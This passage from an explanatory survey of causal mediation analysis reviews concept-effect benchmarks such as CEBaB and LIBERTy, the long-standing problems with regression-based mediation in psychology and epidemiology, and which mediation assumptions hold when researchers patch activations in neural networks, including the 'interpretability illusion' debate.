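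The two goals tend to conflict. Nonlinear interventions can reach traces that a projection misses, but as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out, they may also do more collateral damage, making it unclear which change altered the model's behaviour. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that a newer method, HDMI, was usually more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient-based methods on grammatical tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. However, these scores come from probes, so they measure what a probe can read from the altered vectors, which may differ from what the model uses.

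### CEBaB: a test against human edits

Feder and colleagues could test only concepts that a program can edit. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leaving everything else alone. "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter", or lose its mention of the lobster. This produced 15,089 texts in total. Five other workers rated each text, and in 99% of the edits a majority agreed on the intended label.

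With such pairs, the effect of a concept on a model is the difference between the model's outputs for the two texts. In a BERT model trained to predict star ratings, changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings for the same edits. For noise, the figures were 0.75 for the model and 0.72 for humans.

Abraham and colleagues then used seven methods to estimate the effect for each review without using its edited version. They scored the estimates on direction, size and both together. The best method overall was a baseline called approximate counterfactuals. It finds a different real review whose predicted labels match those of the edited version, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the original review and this match. INLP tied for best on direction, but CausaLM did not match the baseline on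 any of the three measures.

The comparison somewhat favored the matching baseline, which was given the value the concept would change to. CausaLM and INLP were not, and could only estimate the effect of a change to "not mentioned". CausaLM may have had a further disadvantage. It trains a new encoder and classifier, so its estimate also includes any other differences between the new model and the one it is supposed to explain. INLP and the baseline both use the original model, which Abraham and colleagues suggest may be why they did better.

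Later work tried to supply the missing target value. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, split a text's vector x into a part x∥ from which a linear classifier can predict the concept and a remainder x⊥ from which it cannot. They keep the remainder and predict a new concept part from it:

x(new) = x⊥ + W(z) x⊥ + b(z)

W(z) and b(z) come from a linear regression on real texts in which the concept has the target value z. The concept part of the new vector is therefore typical of such texts, given everything else about the original text. The table compares the method's errors on CEBaB with those of matching and of random guesses.

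| What the error measures | Random | Matched review | Replaced concept part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Size of the effect | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Replacement estimated the sizes of effects better than matching did but their directions slightly worse, and the differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs. The method also overestimated some average effects. It estimated the effect of changing ambiance from bad to good at 1.73 stars, while the edited reviews gave 1.24. On synthetic sentences where gender had no correlation with mood, it underestimated the effect of switching gender, giving 0.013 when the true value was 0.159. Guerner and colleagues likewise report that intervening on the value of a concept made INLP and LEACE better estimators on CEBaB.

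### Counterfactuals written by language models

When Feder and colleagues developed CausaLM, no program could reliably rewrite an article so that only one concept changed. Language models can now attempt this, and in 2023 Gat and colleagues found that such rewrites estimated effects on CEBaB better than matching did. In *LIBERTy* (2026), Toker, Calderon and colleagues found that matching did better on a benchmark that defines counterfactuals more strictly.

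Each LIBERTy dataset starts with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept from its causes and some random noise. One dataset consists of interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts the risk of violence at work. Another has posts describing symptoms, from which it predicts a disease, and the third has personal statements by job applicants, from which it predicts how qualified they are. Every graph has at least eight concepts. To create a text and its counterfactual, Toker and colleagues proceed as follows:

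1. Draw the noise and compute the value of every concept.
2. Give these values to GPT-4o, together with a persona and a template for the text, and let it write the text with no randomness in its choice of words.
3. Change one concept, keep the same noise, and recompute every concept that depends on it.
4. Let GPT-4o write a new text from the new values, with the same persona and template.

Step 3 makes these counterfactuals different from CEBaB's. In the dataset of job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender may change those too. The measured effect of gender on the model includes the effects of those changes, whereas CEBaB's editors held all other aspects fixed.

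Toker and colleagues tested methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the data, and used Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without further training. They measured the error of each estimate and also order-faithfulness, which compares two possible changes to the same text. Order-faithfulness is the share of output classes for which the method correctly identifies which change raises the class's probability more. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

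| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by an encoder trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values (CEBaB's baseline) | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
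| Erasure with LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The LEACE figures come only from the disease dataset and the open-weight models. The language model's rewrites had a similar error on that dataset, 0.67, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method. Matching also did better than an eighth method, ConceptSHAP, which ranks concepts across a whole dataset.

Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit short reviews much as people do, and people had written the reference texts. In LIBERTy, a good counterfactual has to follow the equations, which the rewriting model does not have access to. But LIBERTy may favour matching for a similar reason, since the candidate texts come from the same equations and the same writer as the reference texts. The leading method's error was also much lower on DeBERTa-v3 (0.16) than on GPT-4o (0.48). The method compares texts using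 an encoder trained to predict the same label as DeBERTa, so the two models may rely on similar features of a text.

The benchmark can also measure how strongly a model responds to a concept. In the violence data, changing a nurse's gender moved the trained Qwen model's probabilities by 1.314 in total, close to the 1.271 in the equations, but moved Llama's by only 0.227. Toker and colleagues attribute the weak responses of Llama and GPT-4o to demographic concepts to safety training. GPT-4o's response to race in the same dataset does not fit this explanation, because it was larger (0.724) than any other model's and larger than the equations implied (0.484).

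### From a concept to a component

When an edited text exists, it is easy to relate a concept's effect to a component's indirect effect. The original review is the baseline and its edited version is the treatment. If making the food bad lowers a model's predicted rating from 4.2 to 2.6 stars, the concept effect is −1.6, which is the total effect. If patching one head's output from the edited review into the original lowers the rating from 4.2 to 3.8, the head's natural indirect effect (NIE) is −0.4, a quarter of the total effect. Edited reviews often differ in length from the originals, so patching is simplest at a position that both have, such as the special token at the start of every BERT input.

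Without an edited text, a counterfactual representation can take its place. Let h be the vector at some layer, h* its counterfactual version, and M a component in a later layer. Then

concept effect through the layer = Y(h*) − Y(h)

part of it through M = Y(h, M(h*)) − Y(h)

The second line is ordinary activation patching, where the component's new value comes from the run on h*. AlterRep measures the first line. Its result is itself an estimated NIE, with the vector for the hidden verb as the mediator, because the sentence stays the same and only that vector changes. This estimate leaves out any influence the clause boundary has through other word positions.

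CausaLM does not fit this scheme, because a head in the retrained encoder may compute something different from the head in the same place in the original, in which case its output is not the value the original head would have had. Linear interventions avoid this problem, but any error in h* carries over to the component's score. For example, if changing the vector's information about food also changes its information about service, a head that responds only to service will appear to mediate the effect of food.

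## What went wrong with mediation analysis in psychology and epidemiology?

Psychologists routinely used mediation analysis before Robins and Greenland defined direct and indirect effects in terms of counterfactuals in 1992. They estimated the effects by regression, usually without asking when a regression coefficient equals a causal effect. Statisticians and epidemiologists later worked out the necessary conditions, one of which no experiment can test.

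### Three regressions

The standard procedure came from *The Moderator–Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986). It uses three linear regressions, with X as the treatment, M as the mediator and Y as the outcome:

M = i1 + aX + e1

Y = i2 + cX + e2

Y = i3 + dX + bM + e3

The letters a, b, c and d are now coefficients, so a no longer stands for the treatment. The i terms are constants, and each e stands for everything else that affects the variable on the left side of its equation. If the coefficients are causal effects, c is the total effect, d is the direct effect and the product ab is the indirect effect.

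Under Baron and Kenny's rule, M was a mediator if a, b and c were statistically significant and d was smaller than c. Later versions dropped the condition on c, because direct and indirect effects can cancel. The textbook chapter *Traditional Approach* gives the usual labels, which are "full" mediation if d is no longer significant and "partial" mediation if d is smaller than c but still significant.

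These labels depend on sample size. A direct effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.05 is significant, so the mediation is labeled partial. With a tenth as many participants, the standard error would be about 0.16, so the same direct effect would not be significant and the mediation would be labeled full. Methodologists have long argued for abandoning the distinction, but a PubMed search still found "partial mediation" in 111 publications from 2024 and "full mediation" in 44.

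The procedure required only three measured variables and ordinary software, and it spread far beyond social psychology. A Web of Science search found more than 10,000 articles that used mediation analysis in 2021, over 3,000 of them in psychology. By then most researchers tested the product ab directly, often by recomputing it on many random resamples of their data. Resampling gives better confidence intervals but relies on the same causal assumptions.

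### Why randomising the treatment is not enough

Raudenbush and Hong (2017), in *Three Mediation Stories, Three Analytic Strategies*, ask whether moving to an affluent neighbourhood reduces mothers' depression by reducing their exposure to violence. Let M be a mother's safety and Y her mental health, with higher values better for both. Suppose a lottery decides who moves. This makes movers and stayers comparable, but it doesn't randomize safety among the movers. A violent partner could reduce both a mother's safety and her mental health wherever she lives. If the researchers haven't measured whether a mother has a violent partner, the partner's effect is part of both e1 and e3.

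To see what happens to the estimate of b, note that the third regression uses only the variation in M that X does not predict, which is e1. In a large sample, the estimate therefore tends to cov(e1, Y)/var(e1). Because of the lottery, X is unrelated to e1, so the only parts of Y that vary with e1 are b × e1 and e3. This gives

estimate of b → cov(e1, b × e1 + e3)/var(e1) = b + cov(e1, e3)/var(e1)

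The lottery keeps the estimates of a and c correct. Since c = d + ab, any error in the indirect effect must appear in the direct effect with the opposite sign:

estimate of d → d − a × cov(e1, e3)/var(e1)

Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and d = 0.5, so safety has no effect on mental health. Let e1 and e3 each be the sum of one shared cause and some separate noise, all with variance 1. Then cov(e1, e3) = 1 and var(e1) = 2, so the estimate of b tends to 0.5. The estimated indirect effect therefore tends to 0.5 and the estimated direct effect to zero, and a larger sample only narrows the confidence intervals around these wrong values. A researcher who applied the usual rule would wrongly conclude that safety fully mediates the effect.

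Omitted causes inflate estimates of mediation when they create a correlation between the mediator and the outcome that has the same sign as the mediator's supposed effect. This is probably the usual case, because researchers choose mediators that they expect to correlate with the outcome, and much of what raises one will raise the other. But in the study of Taiwanese families described earlier, Chetty and Imai give an indirect effect of 0.0022 from ordinary regression, a tenth of the figure from the analysis that used twin births. The twin-based figure is imprecise, but it suggests that ordinary regression understated the mediation. Random error in measuring the mediator also tends to make the estimate of b too small.

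### Experiments on the mediator

*Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (Bullock, Green and Ha, 2010) explains why running a second experiment that randomises the mediator often doesn't fix the problem either.

Manipulating one mediator may also change others. Extra police patrols might make mothers safer, but they might also make the streets quieter or give residents more confidence in the authorities. Any of these could affect depression, and researchers would attribute the combined effect to safety. The problem is worse for psychological mediators such as self-esteem, which researchers can change only indirectly, for example by praising people.

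A manipulation also reveals the mediator's effect only in people whose mediator it changes. Researchers usually can't tell who these people are, and they may differ from the people whose mediator the original treatment changes.

Finally, effects vary between people, so the product of two average effects can be wrong, as noted earlier. In an extreme case, half the subjects have a = 2 and b = 0, while the other half have a = 0 and b = 2. The treatment changes the mediator in the first half, where the mediator has no effect on the outcome. In the second half the mediator matters, but the treatment doesn't change it. Nobody has an indirect effect. Yet a and b both average 1, so the product of the averages is 1. The correct formula is

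average of ab = (average of a) × (average of b) + cov(a, b)

and the covariance here is −1, which brings the answer back to zero. Separate experiments on the treatment and the mediator reveal the two averages but not the covariance.

In this population the estimate also depends on whose mediator the manipulation changes. If it changes everyone's, the researchers find an average b of 1 and report an indirect effect of 1. If it changes the mediator only in the first half, they report 0, and if only in the second half, 2. Bullock, Green and Ha recommend looking for subgroups in which effects differ, but researchers can do this only for characteristics they have measured.

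### What published studies did

*Unwarranted inferences from statistical mediation tests* (Fiedler and Harris, 2018) reviewed the mediation analyses published in 2015 in journals on ScienceDirect. The vast majority of the studies considered neither a different mediator nor a different causal order. The data cannot settle the order by themselves, because a model in which the mediator affects the outcome and one in which the outcome affects the mediator can fit three correlated variables equally well. A significant value of ab is not evidence for one model over the other.

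*The "Goldilocks Zone"* (Götz, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,569 mediation tests published in five leading psychology journals in 2018 and 2019. Among tests of hypothesised effects, 76% supported the hypothesis, even though most of these tests probably had too little statistical power. Confidence intervals that only just excluded zero were 3.6 to 4.4 times as common as those that only just included it. Sample size made no detectable difference to whether an interval excluded zero, although larger studies should detect more effects.

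These patterns suggest that some researchers adjusted their analyses until the result was significant. But journals that reject null results, and authors who leave them out, would produce similar patterns. The odds of excluding zero were nearly 18 times as high for hypothesised tests as for others, perhaps partly because authors presented successful tests as hypotheses afterwards.

In epidemiology, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* (Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues, 2021) found that 70.7% of 174 studies from 2015 to 2019 used traditional methods rather than counterfactual ones. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* covers a random sample of 50 health studies from 2017 to 2019. Only 10% stated their assumptions, and 14% tested how sensitive their results were to unmeasured confounding. In 64%, researchers measured the mediator and the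 outcome at the same time, so they could not show that the mediator changed first.

Part of the trouble is that one diagram, with arrows from X to M to Y, can stand for different questions. Raudenbush and Hong contrast the neighbourhood example with a study of whether bedtime reading explains why children of more educated parents read better. If the researchers only want to explain a gap between families, they need the causal effect of reading but not of education. Another question is whether college raises earnings by improving cognitive skill. Nobody can assign people a level of skill, so Raudenbush and Hong suggest asking whether college raises the earnings of people whose skill it would not change. If it does, skill can't be the whole explanation. But researchers have to predict who these people are from their other characteristics.

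### The birth-weight paradox

Omitted common causes can even make a harmful exposure look protective. Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to be underweight and more likely to die. But Jacob Yerushalmy reported in 1971 that among underweight babies, smokers' babies died less often than non-smokers' babies.

Hernández-Díaz, Schisterman and Hernán proposed an explanation in 2006. Smoking is only one cause of low birth weight, and others, such as birth defects, are much more dangerous. An underweight baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, and that reason is often worse than smoking.

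The paradox appears in a made-up example where birth weight has no effect on survival. One baby in 20 has a defect, which always causes low weight and raises the risk of death from 1% to 20%. Smoking adds one percentage point to every baby's risk and causes low weight in a fifth of the babies without defects. The table shows 10,000 babies in each group.

| | Mother does not smoke | Mother smokes |
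|---|---|---|
| Small, with a defect | 500 babies, 100 deaths | 500 babies, 105 deaths |
| Small, no defect | None | 1,900 babies, 38 deaths |
| Normal weight | 9,500 babies, 95 deaths | 7,600 babies, 152 deaths |
| Risk of death if small | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Risk of death overall | 1.95% | 2.95% |

Smoking harms every baby, but among small babies the death rate is more than three times as high when the mother does not smoke. A researcher who holds birth weight fixed to isolate the direct effect of smoking compares nonsmokers' babies who have defects with smokers' babies who are mostly free of them. The lottery example had the same fault, with a violent partner in place of the birth defect.

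### Sequential ignorability

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) used the name sequential ignorability for a set of conditions that allow researchers to estimate natural effects from data. Let T be 1 for the treatment and 0 for the baseline, and let C be the background characteristics that researchers have measured before treatment. In the version that Chetty and Imai set out, the conditions are

{Y(t', m), M(t)} ⊥ T, given C

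Y(t', m) ⊥ M(t), given T = t and C

for all values of t, t' and m, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The first condition holds if the treatment is as good as random among people with the same background. The second requires the same of the mediator, among people with the same background and treatment. Researchers also need people with every relevant combination of treatment and mediator.

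Under these conditions, the average of the mixed outcome, in which people get the treatment but keep their baseline mediator, is

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | T = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | T = 0)

where the sum runs over the values of m. (With background characteristics, researchers apply the formula within each group and average the results.) It takes the outcomes of treated people and weights them by how common each mediator value is among untreated people.

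In the birth-weight example, 5% of non-smokers' babies are small. The formula gives 0.05 × 6.0% + 0.95 × 2.0% = 2.2%. Subtracting the non-smokers' risk of 1.95% leaves a natural direct effect (NDE) of about 0.25 percentage points. The true direct effect is the full 1.0 point, so the formula assigns three quarters of the harm to a mediator that does not affect survival. The second condition fails because defects affect both birth weight and death. Randomising the treatment would guarantee the first condition but not the second.

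Measuring the defects would solve the problem in this example because smoking does not cause them. If the treatment affected the common cause, measuring that cause would not be enough, because it would be a recanting witness, like pneumonia in the AZT example. Researchers could then still estimate a controlled direct effect (CDE), but they would need further assumptions to estimate the natural effects.

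### Independence between two worlds

When t' and t differ, the second condition requires Y(1, m), a person's outcome under the treatment, to be independent of M(0), the same person's mediator under the baseline. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, explain that no ordinary trial can check this because nobody can be under both the treatment and the baseline at once.

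Knee-replacement surgery is an example, with walking speed as the mediator and quality of life as the outcome. Suppose that after surgery, half of patients would have a good quality of life if they walked at normal speed, and none would if they walked slowly. Suppose also that without surgery, half would walk at normal speed and the rest slowly. The share of patients who would have a good quality of life with surgery, but at the walking speed they would have had without it, depends on how much these two halves overlap. It is 50% if they are the same people, 25% if being in one is independent of being in the other, and zero if no patient is in both. Trials can measure the size of each group but not the overlap.

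Randomising the mediator as well does not help. Chetty and Imai note that when one trial randomises the treatment and another randomises both the treatment and the mediator, the possible range for the natural effects still includes zero. A crossover trial could resolve this by giving each person the other treatment while holding the mediator at its earlier value, but only if the first treatment has no lasting effect, which is impossible for a knee replacement.

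Pearl defends cross-world independence by starting from a model in which each variable has its own equation and error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. The assumption then follows, as long as the treatment does not affect a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes Pearl's view that the assumption is the missing link between two feasible experiments, one measuring Y(1, m) and the other M(0). Robins and Richardson object that the conclusion then depends on an assumption no experiment could refute. They prefer models whose assumptions concern only one condition at a time, but these models do not determine the natural effects.

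Cross-world independence can fail even without an ordinary confounder, which makes the dispute more important. In an example from Andrews and Didelez, a gene damages the knee joint and slows walking, but has no effect on an artificial knee. The gene also worsens surgical scars, which lower quality of life without affecting walking speed. Among people who have surgery, the gene therefore affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among those who don't, it affects quality of life only by slowing their walking. Neither group has any confounding, so researchers can correctly estimate every effect that a trial could measure. But the gene still links M(0), walking speed without surgery, to Y(1, m), quality of life with surgery and walking speed set to m, so cross-world independence fails.

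Andrews and Didelez know of no gene with all these properties, though they consider one plausible. In their simulations with a yes-or-no outcome, the largest error for realistic parameter values occurred when the true NDE was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017, which is off by almost 70%. Without assuming cross-world independence, the same data were consistent with any NDE between −0.42 and 0.57, so even its sign was uncertain.

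### Replies to the critics

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an omitted cause would have to be to overturn a result. In the linear model above, let ρ be the correlation between e1 and e3. The usual analysis assumes that ρ is zero. Imai and his colleagues recompute the indirect effect for a range of values of ρ and report the value at which the effect reaches zero. That value equals the correlation between e1 and e2, which researchers can estimate from the first two regressions.

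In the earlier example with a useless mediator, that correlation is 0.5. A single omitted variable could produce it by explaining half of the unexplained variation in the mediator and half in the outcome, or a quarter of one and all of the other. Readers have to judge whether such a variable is likely to exist, because the method cannot determine this. Andrews and Didelez knew of no sensitivity analysis for violations like the one involving the knee-surgery gene.

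Other researchers avoid the cross-world assumption by estimating interventional effects, which use randomly drawn mediator values. In principle, a trial can test claims about these effects. *A First Course in Causal Inference* shows that the formula for natural effects also gives the interventional effects when the other assumptions hold. The estimate is then the same whether or not one accepts the cross-world assumption, though its interpretation differs.

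However, an interventional indirect effect can be nonzero even when the treatment affects no one through the mediator. In the population where half the people have a = 2 and b = 0 and the rest have a = 0 and b = 2, the interventional indirect effect is 1, because the random draw gives some of the second half the mediator values that the treatment produced in the first half. This is a real effect of redistributing the mediator among people.

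The separable effects approach splits the treatment into parts instead. Robins and Richardson imagine that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, while the other substances in cigarettes act only in other ways. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then measure the direct effect of smoking without setting anyone's blood pressure. This approach requires a credible way to split the treatment, which is difficult to find for a treatment like moving house.

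Andrews and Didelez still consider natural effects useful for studying how a treatment works, though they accept that cross-world independence is untestable and that no well-defined intervention produces the mixed outcome. They add that cross-world independence is sufficient but not necessary for identifying these effects. For example, if the direct effect of the treatment on each person is the same at every value of the mediator, the NDE equals the CDE, which can be identified under ordinary conditions. Researchers can partly test this assumption by checking whether the average CDE is the same at every value of the mediator.

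### Practice by 2026

Reporting standards are clearer than they were. *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (Lee, Cashin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a checklist called AGReMA. It built on an overview of 54 systematic reviews, which had found that incomplete reporting made mediation studies hard to interpret or reproduce. The full checklist has 25 items, and a shorter version has nine. AGReMA asks researchers to draw their assumed causal model, state their causal assumptions, and report any sensitivity analyses. A study that meets all these requirements can still have an unmeasured confounder, but readers can see which assumptions its conclusion depends on.

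*Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, a 2026 study of cardiac arrest, is a good example of the newer practice. It treats the return of a heartbeat before hospital as the mediator between resuscitation by a bystander and the later condition of the brain. The researchers list four conditions for a causal interpretation and report that heart rhythm breaks one of them. Ambulance crews record the rhythm only after chest compressions have begun, so the compressions may have changed it. The researchers therefore present the estimates adjusted for rhythm as a conservative lower bound. They also report E-values, which indicate how strongly an unmeasured confounder would have to be associated with both the exposure and the outcome to explain away a result.

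Some newer methods need weaker assumptions. In their 2025 lecture, Chetty and Imai describe a test by Kwon and Roth of whether a treatment works entirely through one mediator. Suppose the treatment is random, the mediator is either present or absent, and the treatment never removes it. Anyone who lacks the mediator under the treatment would then also lack it at baseline. If the treatment works only through the mediator, these people would have the same outcome either way, so the share of people who both lack the mediator and recover can't be higher under the treatment. If it is higher, the treatment must also work through another route, even if something else affects both the mediator and recovery. The test can rule out full mediation, but it can't measure how much of an effect is indirect.

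Psychologists still disagree about mediation analysis. *Rethinking Mediation*, a 2026 symposium at the annual convention of the Association for Psychological Science, described it as "central yet contested". The talks covered preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before seeing the results, and ways to detect illusory indirect effects that arise because effects vary between people.

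Better statistics have not always brought better study designs. *Mediators of the Pain–Depression Relationship in Adults with Chronic Pain*, a 2026 review of 34 studies, rates the statistical methods as appropriate in 32 of them, but only 20 studies controlled for possible confounders. Two studies established that the exposure changed before the mediator, and six established that the mediator changed before the outcome.

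## Which assumptions of mediation theory hold in a neural network?

Mediation studies of people go wrong mainly because researchers cannot observe every common cause of the mediator and the outcome, or the same person under both conditions. Neural networks avoid both problems, but some assumptions that are often safe in studies of people are harder to justify. In a drug trial, the treatment is known, blood pressure is a real property of the patient, and the outcome is a single measurement. In a language model, it can be unclear what the treatment is, whether the mediator is a real property of the model, and which measurement should count as the outcome.

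| Assumption | Verdict for a network |
|---|---|
| No hidden common causes of mediator and outcome | Met |
| Researchers can determine the cross-world outcome Y(a, M(a')) | Met, with one patched run |
| The treatment is well defined | Met for the edit to the text, strained for the concept behind it |
| The intervention moves only the mediator | Met for a single number, strained for a concept, sometimes broken for a learned direction |
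| The patched state is realistic | Often broken, with consequences that depend on the claim |
| The mediator is a natural variable | Strained for neurons and heads, broken for arbitrary directions |
| There is a single outcome | Met for the next word, broken for long outputs |

### Hidden common causes and cross-world outcomes

The mediator and the outcome have common causes in a network, since many earlier components affect both. Two neurons' activations may be correlated only because both depend on the same word. Regressing the output on one neuron's value over many prompts could therefore mislead in the same way as regressing mothers' depression on their safety.

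However, none of these causes is hidden, because a network is what Mueller calls a "complete" causal graph. Anyone with access to its internals can record all of it. Patching does not require such a record, because the experimenter sets the neuron directly and leaves everything before it at the baseline, so no common cause differs between the two runs. Epidemiologists' tools for unmeasured confounding, such as E-values, are therefore unnecessary here.

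Researchers do not need to assume cross-world independence either, because a patched run produces Y(a, M(a')) directly. The remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary sampling. An average over 300 prompts only estimates the average effect for other sentences, and the estimate is poor if those sentences are of a different kind.

### What the edit changes

Replacing "nurse" with "man" is an exact edit to a text, but it is ambiguous as a change of gender, because the two words also differ in whether they name an occupation and in the contexts where they occur. A neuron that responds to medical words could therefore have a natural indirect effect (NIE) for this edit, even if it does not respond to gender.

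Using the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities as the outcome removes part of the problem. In the example from Vig and colleagues, the edit raises the combined probability of "he" and "she" from 25.5% to 33.9%. An edit that raised both by the same factor would not change the ratio. But if the medical neuron favours "she", it does change the ratio, and researchers then have to decide whether that effect is a stereotype about nurses or something else.

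Changing "woman" to "man" is a narrower edit, but it doesn't test a stereotype about an occupation. Researchers could use all three words, "nurse", "woman" and "man". On a logarithmic scale, the total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the sum of the effects of changing "nurse" to "woman", which mostly removes the occupation, and "woman" to "man", which mostly changes the gender.

The same ambiguity affects tasks with a right answer. In the sentences about Mary and John, swapping the two names leaves one name repeated, while inserting three unrelated names removes the repetition. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by total indirect effect (TIE) under each edit. With unrelated names, induction head 5.5 ranked second. With swapped names, none of the four induction heads reached the top 26. Both rankings are correct because the heads that help detect a repetition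 matter when the edit removes it and matter much less when the edit only changes which name is repeated.

### Changing only the mediator

Patching a neuron may change more than one concept, just as extra police patrols in an experiment on people may change more than a mother's safety. The experimenter can set the neuron's value precisely, but Mueller and colleagues point out that one neuron might respond to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Patching it would then replace its information about all three. Using a closely matched pair of prompts reduces this problem, because features that the prompts share contribute equally to the neuron's value on each prompt. Whole layers carry many more features, and intervening on them often has side effects.

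*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a direction, which should isolate a concept better than patching a neuron, can have the expected effect through a part of the network that is inactive in both unmodified runs.

Two coordinates are enough to see how. Suppose that the first coordinate of a layer's vector differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, so it is causally disconnected. The second coordinate would affect later layers, but it is zero under both prompts, so it is dormant. The vector is h(a') = (−1, 0) under the baseline and h(a) = (1, 0) under the treatment. The information that matters bypasses this layer through the residual stream, as a signal s that is −1 under the baseline and 1 under the treatment. The outcome is

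Y = s + 2h₂

where h₂ is the second coordinate. Then Y(a') = −1 and Y(a) = 1, so the total effect is 2, and the layer carries none of it.

Now patch along the diagonal, u = (1, 1)/√2. The two vectors differ by (2, 0), and the component of that difference along u is √2. The patched vector is therefore

h(new) = (−1, 0) + √2 u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

and the outcome is −1 + 2 = 1, exactly as under the treatment.

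| Part patched | Patched vector | Outcome | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| Diagonal (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Other diagonal (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 | −2 |

The difference in the disconnected coordinate has activated the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect would pick the diagonal, which mixes the two coordinates equally.

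This can easily happen in transformers. An MLP in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neuron values to 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron values are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look in the layer-8 MLP for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but earlier work had found that it contributed little to the task. For comparison, they repeated the search in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Values above 100% mean that the average preference reversed.

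| Place | Learned direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so there they removed the part that does not affect the main name movers' queries.)

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole component slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers then computed the patch's effect using an MLP with random weights and found a direction that reduced the logit difference even more. The effect of such a patch therefore isn't evidence that the layer has learned anything about the task.

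The same geometry may explain why the editing method ROME works in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening along single directions. Without the disconnected part, these interventions had almost no effect.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They see the phenomenon as a fact about how networks represent information and argue that the test for it can reject a correct explanation.

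The example is a toy network from the original paper that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output. Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8, so the test classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

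The output of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. The rescaled remainder of (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also gives 5. Neither version of the test singles out the correct direction, because this network has only one output number and so only one direction that affects it. The test is more informative in an MLP with 768 outputs.

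Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the prediction to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They add that measuring an effect as a share of the logit difference can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50% with no change in behaviour. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues also doubt that the directions in the experiments on facts would work for other pairs of facts, since Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair.

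The disagreement is more about interpretation than results. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching produced the predicted name 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position, and checking a direction's role by other means.

### States that no input produces

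When an experimenter patches a whole attention head, the head gets a value that it takes under another prompt. But the rest of the network is still processing the baseline prompt, so the combined state may be one that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent and ask when they matter.

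Patching part of a vector can easily create a vector that the network would not naturally produce. Suppose a network's natural vectors fill a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that for any convex region other than a box with sides parallel to the axes, some patch of this kind lands outside the region. Their result covers patches of individual neurons.

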